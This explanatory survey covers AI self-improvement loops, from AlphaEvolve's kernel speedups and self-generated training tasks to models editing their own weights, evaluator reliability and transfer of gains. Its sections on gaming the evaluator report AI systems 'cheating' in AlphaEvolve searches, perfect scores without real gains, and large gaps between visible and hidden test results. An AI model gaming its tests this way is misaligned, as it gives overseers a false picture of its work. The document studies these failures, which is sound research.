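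However, GPT-4o could already read a manual and apply it. The evidence so far suggests that searches can add information and tools that let an agent do new things, but the reasoning needed to use them still comes from the model. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) offers a way to examine this division by sorting the failures of two small models into types, including friction caused by the harness and limits on the model's ability to plan, and counting them before and after tuning. If tuning removes the harness failures but not the planning failures, fixing the latter requires training the model's weights.

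Studies disagree on whether weaker or stronger models gain more from workflow tuning. In *HarnessX*, the weakest model gained most on several benchmarks, including 44 points on simulated household tasks. In *Evo-Harness* (2026), three Claude models gained about four points each and two open-weight models about one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found both patterns in *Self-Harness*. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B gained more than the stronger GLM-5 on Terminal-Bench (18.7 points to 10.9) but less on AppWorld (29.7 to 40.6). These patterns are hard to interpret because a low starting score leaves more room to improve.

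A more direct test would use tasks that the original agent fails in every one of many attempts, even with the same tools and information as the tuned agent. If the tuned agent solves such tasks regularly, the search has created an ability. If it solves only tasks that the original agent solves occasionally, the search has made existing abilities more reliable. Many attempts are needed because an agent that succeeds once in 100 tries on average has a 37 per cent chance of failing 100 times in a row, and a 5 per cent chance of failing 300 times in a row. At *HarnessFlow*'s average cost, 300 attempts would come to about $70 per task.

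## AI applied to training code, training data and chips

Tuning a harness doesn't change the model itself. Improving the model requires new weights, which AI companies normally produce in a training run. The model predicts each next token in a batch of text, and an algorithm measures the errors and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. A large run repeats this step many thousands of times, on thousands of chips over weeks or months. AI can speed up the code that runs on those chips, write tasks for the model to train on, edit the weights directly, or help design the chips.

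### What a kernel does

Most of the arithmetic in a training run is matrix multiplication, which combines two large tables of numbers into a third. A kernel is a small program that carries out one such operation on an accelerator, a chip designed for this kind of arithmetic. A training run uses the same kernels repeatedly, so the time saved by a small speedup in one of them adds up.

Much of a kernel's time can go into fetching numbers. An accelerator has a small, fast memory next to its arithmetic units and a large, slow one further away. Big matrices don't fit in the fast memory, so the kernel computes the result one tile at a time. For two matrices with n rows and n columns, a tile with t rows and t columns needs t rows of the first matrix and t columns of the second, or 2nt numbers. There are (n/t)² tiles, so the kernel fetches

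$$2nt \times \left(\frac{n}{t}\right)^2 = \frac{2n^3}{t}$$

numbers in total. With n = 4,096 and tiles of 64 by 64, that is about 2.1 billion. Tiles of 128 by 128 halve it, but tiles that are too large no longer fit in the fast memory. The best size also depends on the chip and on the shape of the matrices. Engineers either test many sizes for every shape or write a rule that picks one.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

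*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that can write such rules and many other kinds of code. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes a function that scores any version of it.

In each round, AlphaEvolve takes one program from a store of earlier versions and adds it to a prompt, with its scores and a few other programs as inspiration. A language model replies with changes to specific lines. AlphaEvolve applies them, runs the new program and scores it. The tests can get harder in stages, so a bad program fails early and wastes little computing time. Promising programs go into the store for use in later rounds. AlphaEvolve keeps a variety of programs in the store for the same reason that GEPA and ALMA do not always build on the current best version.

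The original version of AlphaEvolve used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many ideas quickly and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones. It needed thousands of proposals per problem, while its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions. With fewer proposals to score, it is practical to use around 100 hours of computing on each one.

Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. In the search for faster ways to multiply matrices, results were worse when every proposal started from the original program or when only a small model made the proposals. They were also worse without a feature that lets the model suggest instructions for its own prompts and stores the good ones separately. That feature changes part of the improver, so AlphaEvolve is slightly recursive in the technical surveys' sense, although its models and scoring function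 stay fixed during a search.

### The effect on Gemini's training

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to write a new tiling rule for an important matrix multiplication kernel in Gemini's training. AlphaEvolve scored each candidate rule by the kernel's actual running time on Google's TPU accelerators. It searched using half of the matrix shapes that engineers used in practice, and DeepMind tested the result on the other half. The rule changes only how the kernel divides up the work, so it can't make the multiplication wrong.

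The kernel became 23 per cent faster on average than with the rule that experts had written, and Gemini's total training time fell by 1 per cent. These figures are consistent if the kernel originally took up about 5.3 per cent of the training time, because a kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast needs 18.7 per cent less time, and 18.7 per cent of 5.3 per cent is 1 per cent. Even an infinitely fast kernel would then have reduced total training time by only 5.3 per cent, an instance of Amdahl's law.

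AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine that has run out of memory can't accept another job, even if its processors are idle. The new rule, a few lines of code, scores each available machine on how well a job would fit its remaining processors and memory. It did better than the old rule on recent workloads that the search had not used, and measurements after Google introduced it confirmed that it recovered 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity. That is a bigger saving than the kernel's, unless training Gemini uses more than 70 per cent of the same capacity. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the rule had already been in use for over a year.

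AlphaEvolve also improved code used to run finished models. It sped up FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, by 32 per cent in a version for one heavily used model. The changes could have introduced errors, so AlphaEvolve compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all inputs.

### Later uses

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the AlphaEvolve system has moved from pilot tests to regular use in the company's infrastructure. In two days, it helped find better rules for what to keep in a cache (a small store of data a computer expects to need again soon), which had previously taken people months. Google has also opened AlphaEvolve to outside companies. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) announced general access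 in July.

People still do much of the work around these searches. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to search for better probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. One large run generated and tested about 2,500 designs. Before a run of that size, the researchers typically built the test environment, tried a small search, and worked out why its results on held-out measures lagged behind the scores it had optimised. They then had to debug the large run too, because parts of the system ran short of computing power.

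One customer, the payments company Klarna, used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models. That is far more than the 1 per cent improvement for Gemini, but Google's engineers had already spent years on their training code, and Klarna's may have been much easier to improve.

### Anthropic's training-speed test

The starting point matters even more in a test that Anthropic repeats with every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. It repeatedly rewrites the code, runs it and times it. On average, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

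Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure "should not be read as a real-world training speedup", because it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. Very inefficient code can become 50 times faster, but a company's main training code has usually had its obvious inefficiencies removed long ago. Comparing models is more informative because each one gets the same task. The rise from 3-fold to 52-fold in under a year is strong evidence that Claude got much better at this kind of work.

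The comparison with people is less exact, because Anthropic's essay gives a time for the human researcher but none for Claude, and it doesn't report how much faster a person could make the code given several days. How much the difference matters also depends on what the faster code is for. A training run that originally lasts 52 minutes would last 13 minutes at 4 times the speed and one minute at 52 times. For someone who needs a single run, the human's version saves 39 minutes and Claude's saves 51. But someone who wants to run as many small experiments as possible can run 13 times as many with Claude's version as with the human's.

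### Models that write their own training tasks

Faster code lets a developer do the same training with less computing. A developer can also get a better model from the same computing by changing the training data. People can write only so many problems with known answers, and a strong model eventually solves most of them. Self-generated training data, meaning examples or tasks that a model produces for its own training, could in principle get harder as the model improves.

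Self-play SWE-RL needs real programs in which the agent can plant bugs. Liu and colleagues discuss two methods that need no existing tasks. In Absolute Zero, a model writes a short program and an input for it, and a computer runs the program to get the output. The model then has to work out the program, the input or the output from the other two, and running code shows whether its answer is right.

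R-Zero trains two copies of the same model in turn. One, the Challenger, learns to write questions that suit the current Solver, and the other, the Solver, then practises answering them. The method has no outside source of correct answers, so the Solver answers each question several times and its most common answer counts as correct.

Both methods reward the model for tasks that it can solve only some of the time. Reinforcement learning of this kind works by comparing attempts at the same task, as in AgeMem's training. If a share p of the attempts succeeds and each success earns a reward of 1, the variance of the rewards is

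$$p(1-p)$$

This is largest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0 or 1. The model therefore learns nothing from a task it always or never solves, and the tasks have to get harder as it improves.

In R-Zero, harder questions also make the majority-vote answers used for training less reliable. On yes-or-no questions, a vote helps only if each attempt is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of five attempts has a 40 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right only 32 per cent of the time, so training mostly reinforces mistakes. The vote is therefore least reliable on the questions the Solver could learn the most from. The problem is milder when a question has many possible answers, because wrong answers then rarely agree, but it still grows as the questions get harder. The Solver's gains should therefore level off around the point where its most common answer stops being usually correct.

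Absolute Zero avoids this problem because the computer supplies the answers, but the model can practise only tasks that it can generate and a short program can check. Chen and colleagues similarly describe training on self-generated data in general as limited by the quality of the signal that the model generates. They name three characteristic failures of self-improvement: a model can keep confirming its own errors, get worse as it trains on its own output, or produce less and less varied output.

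### Models that edit their own weights

In all these methods, a training algorithm changes the weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model change its weights by writing code. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion weights, access to its weights and to its graded answers on practice maths problems. In each session, the model could run code up to 200 times and test edits or read its internal activity up to 20 times. The software blocked ordinary training.

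The model's main weakness was that it often failed to stop. In one session with a short length limit, 80.5 per cent of its answers ran out of tokens, but 96 per cent of the answers it finished were correct. On one problem in the final test, it repeated the same sentence 549 times and never answered.

In the main experiment, the software tested each proposed edit on reserved practice problems, and the model then decided whether to submit it. Over eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. The best edit raised accuracy on 490 held-out problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8 per cent, and another raised it by 4.0 points. Each problem was answered eight times, so neither gain is likely to be due to chance. The best edit increased one setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type, after which fewer answers ran out of tokens. Like much harness tuning, it probably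 helped the model give answers it could already work out, rather than making it better at mathematics.

In another task, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with noise, and the copy could no longer solve any of the test problems. The intact model found the damaged matrix and limited its extreme values, but it also altered 19 undamaged matrices. These changes raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for the intact model. Accuracy would have been 55.0 per cent if the model had changed only the damaged matrix.

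Fan and colleagues write that this ability emerges with scale. The model with 2 billion weights made no edit, the one with 4 billion broke itself and withdrew its edits, and the one with 9 billion submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. But each smaller model had only one session, and all the models came from one family, so these results are only weak evidence of a general trend.

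### AI-assisted chip design

Faster chips speed up every kernel, but they take much longer to develop than code. In 2025, AlphaEvolve proposed removing some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming TPU, though Google's engineers had already heavily optimised the circuit. The designers confirmed that the circuit still worked and added the change to the chip. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that software used later in the design process had independently found the same improvement, so AlphaEvolve's change probably made little difference to the finished chip.

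Google DeepMind's 2026 report calls AlphaEvolve a regular tool for designing the next TPUs, but gives no figures for its contribution. It quotes Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, as saying that a circuit design from AlphaEvolve was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the chip. If Dean means the 2025 circuit, he describes it too favorably.

In June, OpenAI (2026) presented its first chip, Jalapeño, which it developed with the chip company Broadcom for inference (running finished models, not training them). The project took nine months from initial design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. OpenAI believes this is the fastest development of an advanced chip of this type. It attributes the speed to close work between its software and hardware engineers, Broadcom's expertise, and its own models, which accelerated "parts of the design and optimization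 process". OpenAI doesn't say which parts, or how long the project would have taken without the models, so readers can't tell how much of the speed came from AI.

### Which improvements return to their source

For any of this to compound, the improved product has to help the system that made it. The cases differ a great deal in whether this happens and how long it takes:

| Case | What returns to the system that made it | After how long |
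|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve's kernel | Cheaper training for the Gemini models behind later versions of AlphaEvolve | Months |
| Anthropic's speed test | Nothing that Anthropic reports, since it is a test | – |
| Absolute Zero and R-Zero | A stronger model, which writes and solves the next tasks | The next round of training |
| Weight self-editing | Nothing, because every session starts from the original weights | – |
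| AlphaEvolve's circuit | TPUs that can train and run later Gemini models | One chip generation, often years |
| OpenAI's chip | Cheaper running of OpenAI's models | At least 15 months from the initial design, if the first chips enter use at the end of 2026 as planned |

In the experiment by Fan and colleagues, the original model did all the editing, and each submitted edit replaced the one before. The experiment could have been recursive if the edited model had conducted the next session.

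AlphaEvolve uses Gemini and has helped speed up Gemini's training, so its improvements can feed back into AlphaEvolve, but Novikov and colleagues describe the gains as moderate. If each new Gemini helped AlphaEvolve find another 1 per cent saving in training time, then after ten generations training would take 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 per cent, of the original time. At six months per generation, that 9.6 per cent saving would take five years.

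Saving computing on training would make AlphaEvolve better at improving AI only if Google used that computing to train a stronger model, and 1 per cent more computing makes very little difference to a model's ability. AlphaEvolve works better with stronger models, but a new Gemini is stronger mostly for other reasons, such as more computing, better data and new training methods.

The time AlphaEvolve saves engineers may matter more. Novikov and colleagues report that it cut the work of optimising a kernel from several months to days, or from weeks to days according to the company's announcement. They also suggest that AlphaEvolve could improve Gemini more directly if the next version were trained to match what the current one achieves with AlphaEvolve's help. The next AlphaEvolve would then start from a model that had already learned from the results of long searches. This was still a proposal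 in 2025.

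## How the evaluator limits the loop

AlphaEvolve could search for faster kernels because a clock can time each one. A loop keeps the candidates that score highest, so it selects only for qualities that affect the score. Other qualities improve only if they happen to be correlated with the score. Suppose an agent writes software manuals, and the evaluator scores each manual by running its code examples. After many rounds, more of the examples will work. The explanations may also get clearer, because an agent that understands the software better can explain it better. But they could also get worse, because the loop never rejects a manual for being confusing.

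### From proof checkers to self-assessment

Chen and colleagues argue that the quality of its evaluator sets the ceiling of any loop. They rank evaluators by reliability:

| Evaluator | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A proof checker | Few tasks can be stated formally |
| Running the result | Software tests | A wrong program can pass |
| Learned judge | A second model that marks essays | The judge has biases, which a loop can exploit |
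| The model's own assessment | Its confidence in an answer | It shares the model's blind spots |

A proof checker verifies every step of a formal proof mechanically, so a loop can run indefinitely without accepting an invalid proof. Learned judges are much weaker. They agree with people about 80 per cent of the time but tend to favour longer answers and their own writing. If a system optimises hard against such a judge, the true quality of its output first rises and then falls. Self-assessment is weaker still. In one study that Chen and colleagues cite, training that used a model's confidence as the reward mostly reinforced its most confident mistakes. The weaker evaluators remain in use because they can score almost anything.

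Chen and colleagues observe that the gains from self-improvement follow this order, but they call it a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. Formal proof and code may also show larger gains because models are good at them. The best evidence therefore comes from cases where only the feedback changes. ACE's accuracy in labelling financial reports rose when it learned with the correct answers and fell when it learned without them. In another experiment, models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information per round fell by 55 per cent, and a single outside check in the third round restarted progress.

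ReasoningBank and ELITE are exceptions to the pattern. ReasoningBank improved an agent even though its judge was wrong about more than a quarter of the runs, and ELITE never tested its candidates on tasks. The ranking also applies only once a goal has been chosen, so it doesn't help decide which research questions are worth pursuing.

### Self-correction without feedback

In a paper presented in 2024, Huang and colleagues found that language models of the time largely could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. Asking a model to review its answer could even make the answer worse, because a model that cannot tell whether an answer is correct may replace a right one with a wrong one.

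Later work has narrowed this finding. According to Chen and colleagues, self-correction still helps somewhat when a model checks an explicit requirement, such as a word limit, but helps less when it reconsiders an open-ended argument. A study of literary translation with nine models and seven language pairs found that revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and did less for faithfulness to the original. Researchers have also begun training models specifically to verify their answers. However, most new systems avoid the problem by giving the model external information, such as test results or retrieved documents.

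### Which domains have loops

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, surveyed 45 self-improving systems and found that 31 of them, or 69 per cent, use a target that a machine can check:

| What closes the loop | Systems |
|---|---|
| Running code or tests | 14 |
| Matching a known answer or choice | 16 |
| A numerical objective | 1 |
| Reward from a game or simulator | 10 |
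| Expert rubric or outcome in the field | 3 |
| A model as judge | 1 |

The 69 per cent covers the first three rows. Tan and colleagues classify games and simulators as open targets because they have no answer key, but a program still supplies the score. If games and simulators also count as automatic, the share rises to 41 of 45, or 91 per cent.

Most systems that report gains in science also belong to the machine-checkable group, because they use exam questions with known answers. Improvement on these questions does not show that a system is better at research, where someone has to find the question and may need an experiment to answer it.

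Tan and colleagues' second count covered 55 loops across 22 domains. Of these, 53 are in domains where practical work can be checked by tests, simulation or reproducing a published result. Models score between 67.8 and 80.8 per cent on exam-style questions in economics, clinical decision support, law, history and philosophy, but these five domains have only one loop between them, which classifies criminal charges.

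Tan and colleagues conclude that ease of checking, more than the models' ability, determines where loops exist. That is plausible, but their survey included only systems with a numerical result on a named benchmark, which favours domains that are easy to check. Their count also covers only loops that researchers have built, so it doesn't show where loops would fail.

### The Gödel machine

The strictest possible evaluator would require proof that a change is useful. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that rewrites itself only when it has such a proof.

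The program starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the computer, the program's own code, what is known about its environment, and its goal, which is to maximise

$$u = E\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau)\right]$$

Here r(τ) is the reward at time step τ, t is the present and T is the end of the program's life, so u is the total reward the program can still expect. The searcher looks for new code together with a proof that switching to it now gives a higher u than leaving the program unchanged. Once it finds both, the program switches to the new code, which may replace any part of the program, including the proof searcher.

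If the machine leaves its program alone, it can keep searching for other changes. The proof must therefore show that making this change now is better than searching further, which keeps the machine from accepting a small gain that would block a larger one.

Schmidhuber also noted that the machine must ignore some useful changes even with unlimited computing power, because Gödel had shown that any consistent formal system that covers arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. With limited computing power, the machine must also ignore changes whose proofs take too long to find.

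Today's agents face a more basic obstacle, because nobody has the axioms needed to prove that a change to them helps. One useful edit in *Self-Harness* told the agent to create a rough version of its output early. Proving that this edit helps would require axioms that predict how a network with billions of weights responds to the instruction, and which tasks users will bring. Anyone with the benchmark can still test the edit by running the agent and counting the tasks it passes.

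*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) calls the Gödel machine's proof requirement "impractical" and replaces it with benchmark results. Its system keeps an archive of agents that rewrite their own code. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), a feasible Gödel machine "remained elusive" until capable language-model agents arrived, and the systems built since then use tests instead of proofs. Testing lets a system adopt changes whose value nobody can prove, but a test result is evidence only about tasks like those in the test.

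### Why no automatic test is perfect

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) asks whether an automatic test could accept every genuine improvement and nothing else. It treats an agent as a program p, which may run forever. The agent's true score J(p) depends only on what the program does. In the simplest version, J(p) is 1 if the program eventually outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. The test V compares the current agent p with a candidate q, and must always stop and return 1 (accept) or 0 (reject). A candidate may contain any code, including a copy of the test.

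Suppose V is perfect and the current agent outputs 0, so J(p) = 0. Now take a candidate q that runs V on itself and then does the opposite of what the verdict implies:

$$q(0) = 1 - V(p,q)$$

An older theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. If V accepts q, q outputs 0 and is no improvement. If V rejects q, q outputs 1 and is an improvement. V is wrong either way, so no perfect test exists.

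Several ways around this result fail. A program that only has to find one genuine improvement in a list, whenever the list contains one, leads to the same contradiction. Randomness doesn't help a test that must be right at least two-thirds of the time, because a program without randomness could try every possible sequence of coin tosses and return the more likely verdict. Keeping the test secret makes the candidate that defeats it harder to write, but that candidate still exists.

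A test can easily avoid accepting bad changes by rejecting everything, or avoid missing good ones by accepting everything. The Gödel machine has a more useful way to avoid bad changes, which is to accept only those it can prove are improvements, but Moser and colleagues show that any such proof-based test must miss infinitely many improvements.

The full guarantee holds again if the designer limits the number of candidates and the time allowed to generate and run each one. A search program can then run every candidate and return one that beats the current agent, if any does. The self-referring candidate no longer breaks the guarantee, because running the whole search inside itself would exceed its time limit.

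This guarantee covers only the score within the time limit. In a further construction by Moser and colleagues, that score rises in every round while the true score falls. With ten tasks it works as follows:

| Version | Solved in time | Solved too slowly to count | Failed | Measured score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| After 1 round | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
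| After 3 rounds | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| After 5 rounds | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each round turns two slow successes into one fast success and one failure. Every change meets the test's standard, so the test accepts it, and no candidate refers to itself or to the test. An occasional check with a longer time limit would expose the loss. It is an open question how quickly the scores under the two time limits could diverge if the improver adapted to the schedule of the longer checks.

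The theorem has limited consequences for practical loops. It shows that every automatic test fails on some candidate, but such candidates may be rare and useful tests may still be possible. Practical loops already have time limits and finite numbers of candidates, and the theorem does not apply to a test that consults a person. The sequence in which the true score falls is more relevant to practice, although Moser and colleagues constructed it by hand and do not estimate how often anything similar happens. They present the self-referring candidate as a formal counterpart to gaming the evaluator, but gaming does not require self-reference, because any test that leaves something out can reward the wrong change.

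### Gaming the evaluator

EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic was an early case of a system gaming its evaluator, and current systems still do this. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) studied people who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics. A separate AI critic reviewed each experiment before it ran and caught many common weaknesses in the scoring, but gaming remained common. One user recalled that often when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Users succeeded by running a trial search, watching what it exploited, and rewriting the objective.

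Tan and colleagues argue that a system must not be able to change its evaluator, because a real gain and a lowered standard produce the same score inside the loop. But this safeguard is not enough. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a harness search that reached perfect scores on its own tasks without any real improvement, even though the system could not alter the tests or the scoring code. The case for the method therefore depends on held-out tasks that the improver never saw.

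Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far visible tests can mislead. They gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature on its own, while hidden tests used the same features in combination. The measure of gaming is the gap

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

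between the shares of tests passed. Nearly all agents passed almost all the visible tests. For Claude Code, the hidden score was about 43 to 48 percentage points lower, depending on the search method. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had a gap of zero, and longer searches did not reliably close it. The gap also tended to be larger on larger programs. On programs of under 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 points, while on those of over 25,000 lines it reached 100.

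Some of this gap comes from mistakes rather than deliberate exploitation. An agent that tries to connect two features and gets it wrong can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones. The visible score is equally misleading in both cases, but the remedy for mistakes may be a more capable model instead of a better-guarded test.

The hidden tests in *SpecBench* reveal gaming but don't reduce it, because they have no effect on what the agent does. Hidden tests can reduce gaming if the loop uses them to decide what to keep. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected new versions of an agent by their scores on hidden tests. The agent's gaming rate on a separate family of tasks fell from 55 to 32 per cent, which is still high, and they do not identify which changes caused the fall.

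Using hidden tests this way also makes them less independent, as with the second task set in *Self-Harness*. Moser and colleagues point out that an improver can learn to predict a secret test just by seeing which changes are accepted. *Evo-Bench* (2026) avoids this by running its final evaluation only after the chosen harness is frozen and returning nothing to the improver. This keeps the final evaluation independent, but also means its results can't guide the search.

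### What checking costs

*The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) measures how many tokens self-improvement uses. Its agents attempted 105 software tasks and 89 command-line tasks in a fixed order, and each task was scored before an agent could learn from it. All the methods kept the model's weights fixed. Meta-Harness and RRSI rewrite the harness, while EvoSkill builds a library of skills. All three test candidates on earlier tasks before adopting them. SRN, the simplest method, keeps a single note of at most 2,048 tokens. The model revises the note after every four tasks if any of them failed, and SRN adopts the revision without testing it.

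The results cover both sets of tasks and two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna, which makes four settings. The share of tasks solved is the average over these settings, and the token figure is their sum:

| Method | Tasks solved (%) | Total tokens (billions) | Share of improvement cost spent on checking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 54.5 | 0.93 | – |
| ReasoningBank | 53.6 | 1.00 | 0 |
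| Meta-Harness | 57.1 | 2.55 | 74.8 |
| EvoSkill | 55.4 | 3.04 | 78.1 |
| RRSI | 54.9 | 2.73 | 93.6 |
| SRN | 59.2 | 0.95 | 0 |

For the three methods that test candidates, improvement cost more than the tasks themselves in every setting, and checking made up most of that cost. The reason is simple arithmetic. If a loop tests c versions on m earlier tasks after every w new ones, checking costs roughly

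$$\frac{c\,m}{w}$$

times as much as doing the new tasks. In most of these experiments m and w were both four, so comparing one candidate with the current version would cost twice as much as the tasks and bring the total to three times the original. EvoSkill also retested versions it had stored earlier. On the command-line tasks with DeepSeek, this alone took 497 million tokens, compared with 182 million for the tasks.

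SRN used 66 to 71 per cent fewer tokens than these three methods and solved at least as many tasks in every setting. The reduction in tokens is far too large to be noise, but the differences in accuracy are less certain because each method ran only once per setting. SRN's 4.7-point lead over no learning is about 1.3 standard errors if we treat the two sets of results as independent.

SRN still relies on an evaluator, because it uses the benchmark's own tests to identify failed tasks. Many deployed agents have no such tests. SRN saves money by using results that the agent produces anyway. Like SRN, ReasoningBank doesn't test its changes, and it gained nothing here.

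The experiment also spreads the cost of expensive methods over at most 89 tasks, far fewer than a company might run with a harness it had tuned once. ELITE uses scripted checks to avoid most of the cost of testing. According to Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview on a Chinese technology site, ELITE's search was about 8.8 times as fast as the Darwin Gödel Machine's and 3.2 times as fast as the Huxley-Gödel Machine's.

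Checking on four tasks is also very imprecise. For an agent that passes half its tasks, the standard error on four tasks is 25 percentage points, so these methods used most of their improvement budget on tests that could rarely distinguish a better version from a lucky one. The number of tasks needed to confirm a gain grows with the inverse square of its size. In the earlier example, confirming a three-point gain took about 550 held-out tasks. A gain of 1.5 points would take about 2,200, so a loop whose gains halve each round needs four times as many test tasks in each round as in the one before.

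## How far the gains carry beyond their domain

A test can confirm a gain only for the kind of task, the model and the scale that it used. Whether the gain transfers, or carries over, to anything else is a separate question. Suppose a developer has tuned a small model's harness on repairs to Python programs, and the agent now does better on them. The gain could carry over in four directions:

| Transfer to | What the developer wants to know | Test |
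|---|---|---|
| New tasks of the same kind | Does the agent also repair Python programs it has never seen? | Held-out repairs |
| Other domains | Is it any better at legal research? | A benchmark from another field that played no part in the tuning |
| Other models | Does the harness help a different model? | The same harness with the new model and no further tuning |
| Full scale | Does the change still help in the company's largest model? | A trial in production |

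In each test, the developer has to freeze the tuned harness and compare it with the original on the same tasks. In a stricter test, the developer also tunes a second harness directly for the new setting. If direct tuning gains ten points there and the transferred harness gains four, 40 per cent of the available gain carried over.

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (July 2025) found no benchmark that examined whether agents keep their general abilities as they specialise. Several studies in 2026 have since tested improved agents outside the tasks they learned from.

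### New tasks of the same kind

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed *EvoAgentBench* so that practice on the training tasks could help with the test tasks. They had models attempt tasks in web research, programming puzzles, software repair and office work, then extracted reusable procedures, such as a way of debugging, from the records. They chose 528 training tasks and 267 test tasks so that every test task shares at least one procedure with a training task. No task is in both sets.

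Three automatic methods learned from the training tasks. Memento retrieves the most similar past case, ReasoningBank retrieves written lessons, and GEPA tunes one prompt for all tasks. Each ran with three models, two harnesses and four kinds of task, which makes 24 combinations. The table gives the average change in percentage points for each model:

| Method | Qwen3.5 27B | Qwen3.5 397B | Gemma 4 31B | Combinations with a loss |
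|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memento | −2.4 | +1.5 | −0.7 | 7 |
| ReasoningBank | +3.6 | +2.4 | +0.4 | 6 |
| GEPA | +1.2 | +3.5 | +5.7 | 4 |
| Skills written by the benchmark's makers | +7.5 | +10.5 | +5.8 | 0 |

The individual scores have standard errors of two to six points, so many of the losses could be noise, but one is too large for that. Memento cut the smaller Qwen model's score on software repair from 45.8 to 9.5 per cent in one harness, although it slightly raised the same model's score in the other.

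For the last row, Gao and colleagues wrote up the shared procedures as skills and gave each test task the skills for its group. A deployed agent could not do this, because nobody would have sorted its future tasks into groups. But the skills came only from training tasks, so the training tasks contained lessons that help with new ones. The automatic methods either failed to extract these lessons or applied the wrong ones. Tasks that share no procedure with earlier work would presumably gain less.

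### Other benchmarks and other domains

A harness can also get better at new tasks of the same kind without getting better at related work. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) tuned a harness for Claude Opus 4.8 on 120 legal tasks, then tested it on 40 new legal tasks and three benchmarks of other office work.

An ordinary search keeps whichever harness scores highest. The RRSI method restricts the search in several ways. It limits how many edits one candidate may combine, and tightens that limit as the search goes on. A model reads each candidate before it is tested and rejects edits that contain names or answers from the benchmark. A candidate that uses more tokens needs a large enough gain to justify them, and the search marks for deletion parts of the harness that have stopped producing gains.

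| Harness | Tuning tasks | New legal tasks | Other office benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| Ordinary search | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

The ordinary search gained 3.4 points on its tuning tasks and 0.6 on the other office benchmarks, while RRSI gained 1.1 on the tuning tasks and 3.9 on the other benchmarks. A developer who looked only at the tuning scores would pick the worse harness. Two earlier methods, AHE and TTHE, also gained on the tuning tasks but scored below the original harness on the other benchmarks.

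Models scored most of this office work, so the harness might have learned to write in a style that models score highly. To rule this out, Xia and colleagues repeated the experiment with engineering designs graded by simulators, and the tuned harness gained 4.3 points on a benchmark it had not used. In coding, a 6.0-point gain on command-line tasks came with a gain of only 1.8 points on software repair, less than an unchanged agent's score can vary from run to run. RRSI also did less well when others tested it. In Zhang, Li and Wang's comparison of token costs, it solved barely more tasks than an agent that learned nothing.

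*ModularRSI* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer in both directions between command-line tasks and software repair. The tuning tasks, 120 of each kind, came from outside the two benchmarks. On the command-line benchmark, the harness tuned on command-line tasks gained 4.9 points and the one tuned on repairs gained 1.9, so about two-fifths of the gain carried over. On the repair benchmark, tuning on repairs gained 3.0 points and tuning on command-line tasks gained 2.4, so about four-fifths carried over. These fractions are very rough, since the 1.9 points amount to five extra successes in 267 runs. The two domains are also similar, since both involve programming.

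Here too, restricting the search helped. Wu and colleagues divided the harness into five parts, including tool use and context handling, tuned each one separately and then combined them. With the same budget, two searches that could change all the parts at once ended 1.1 and 3.4 points below the original harness. One explanation is that making many changes together makes it impossible to tell which ones helped.

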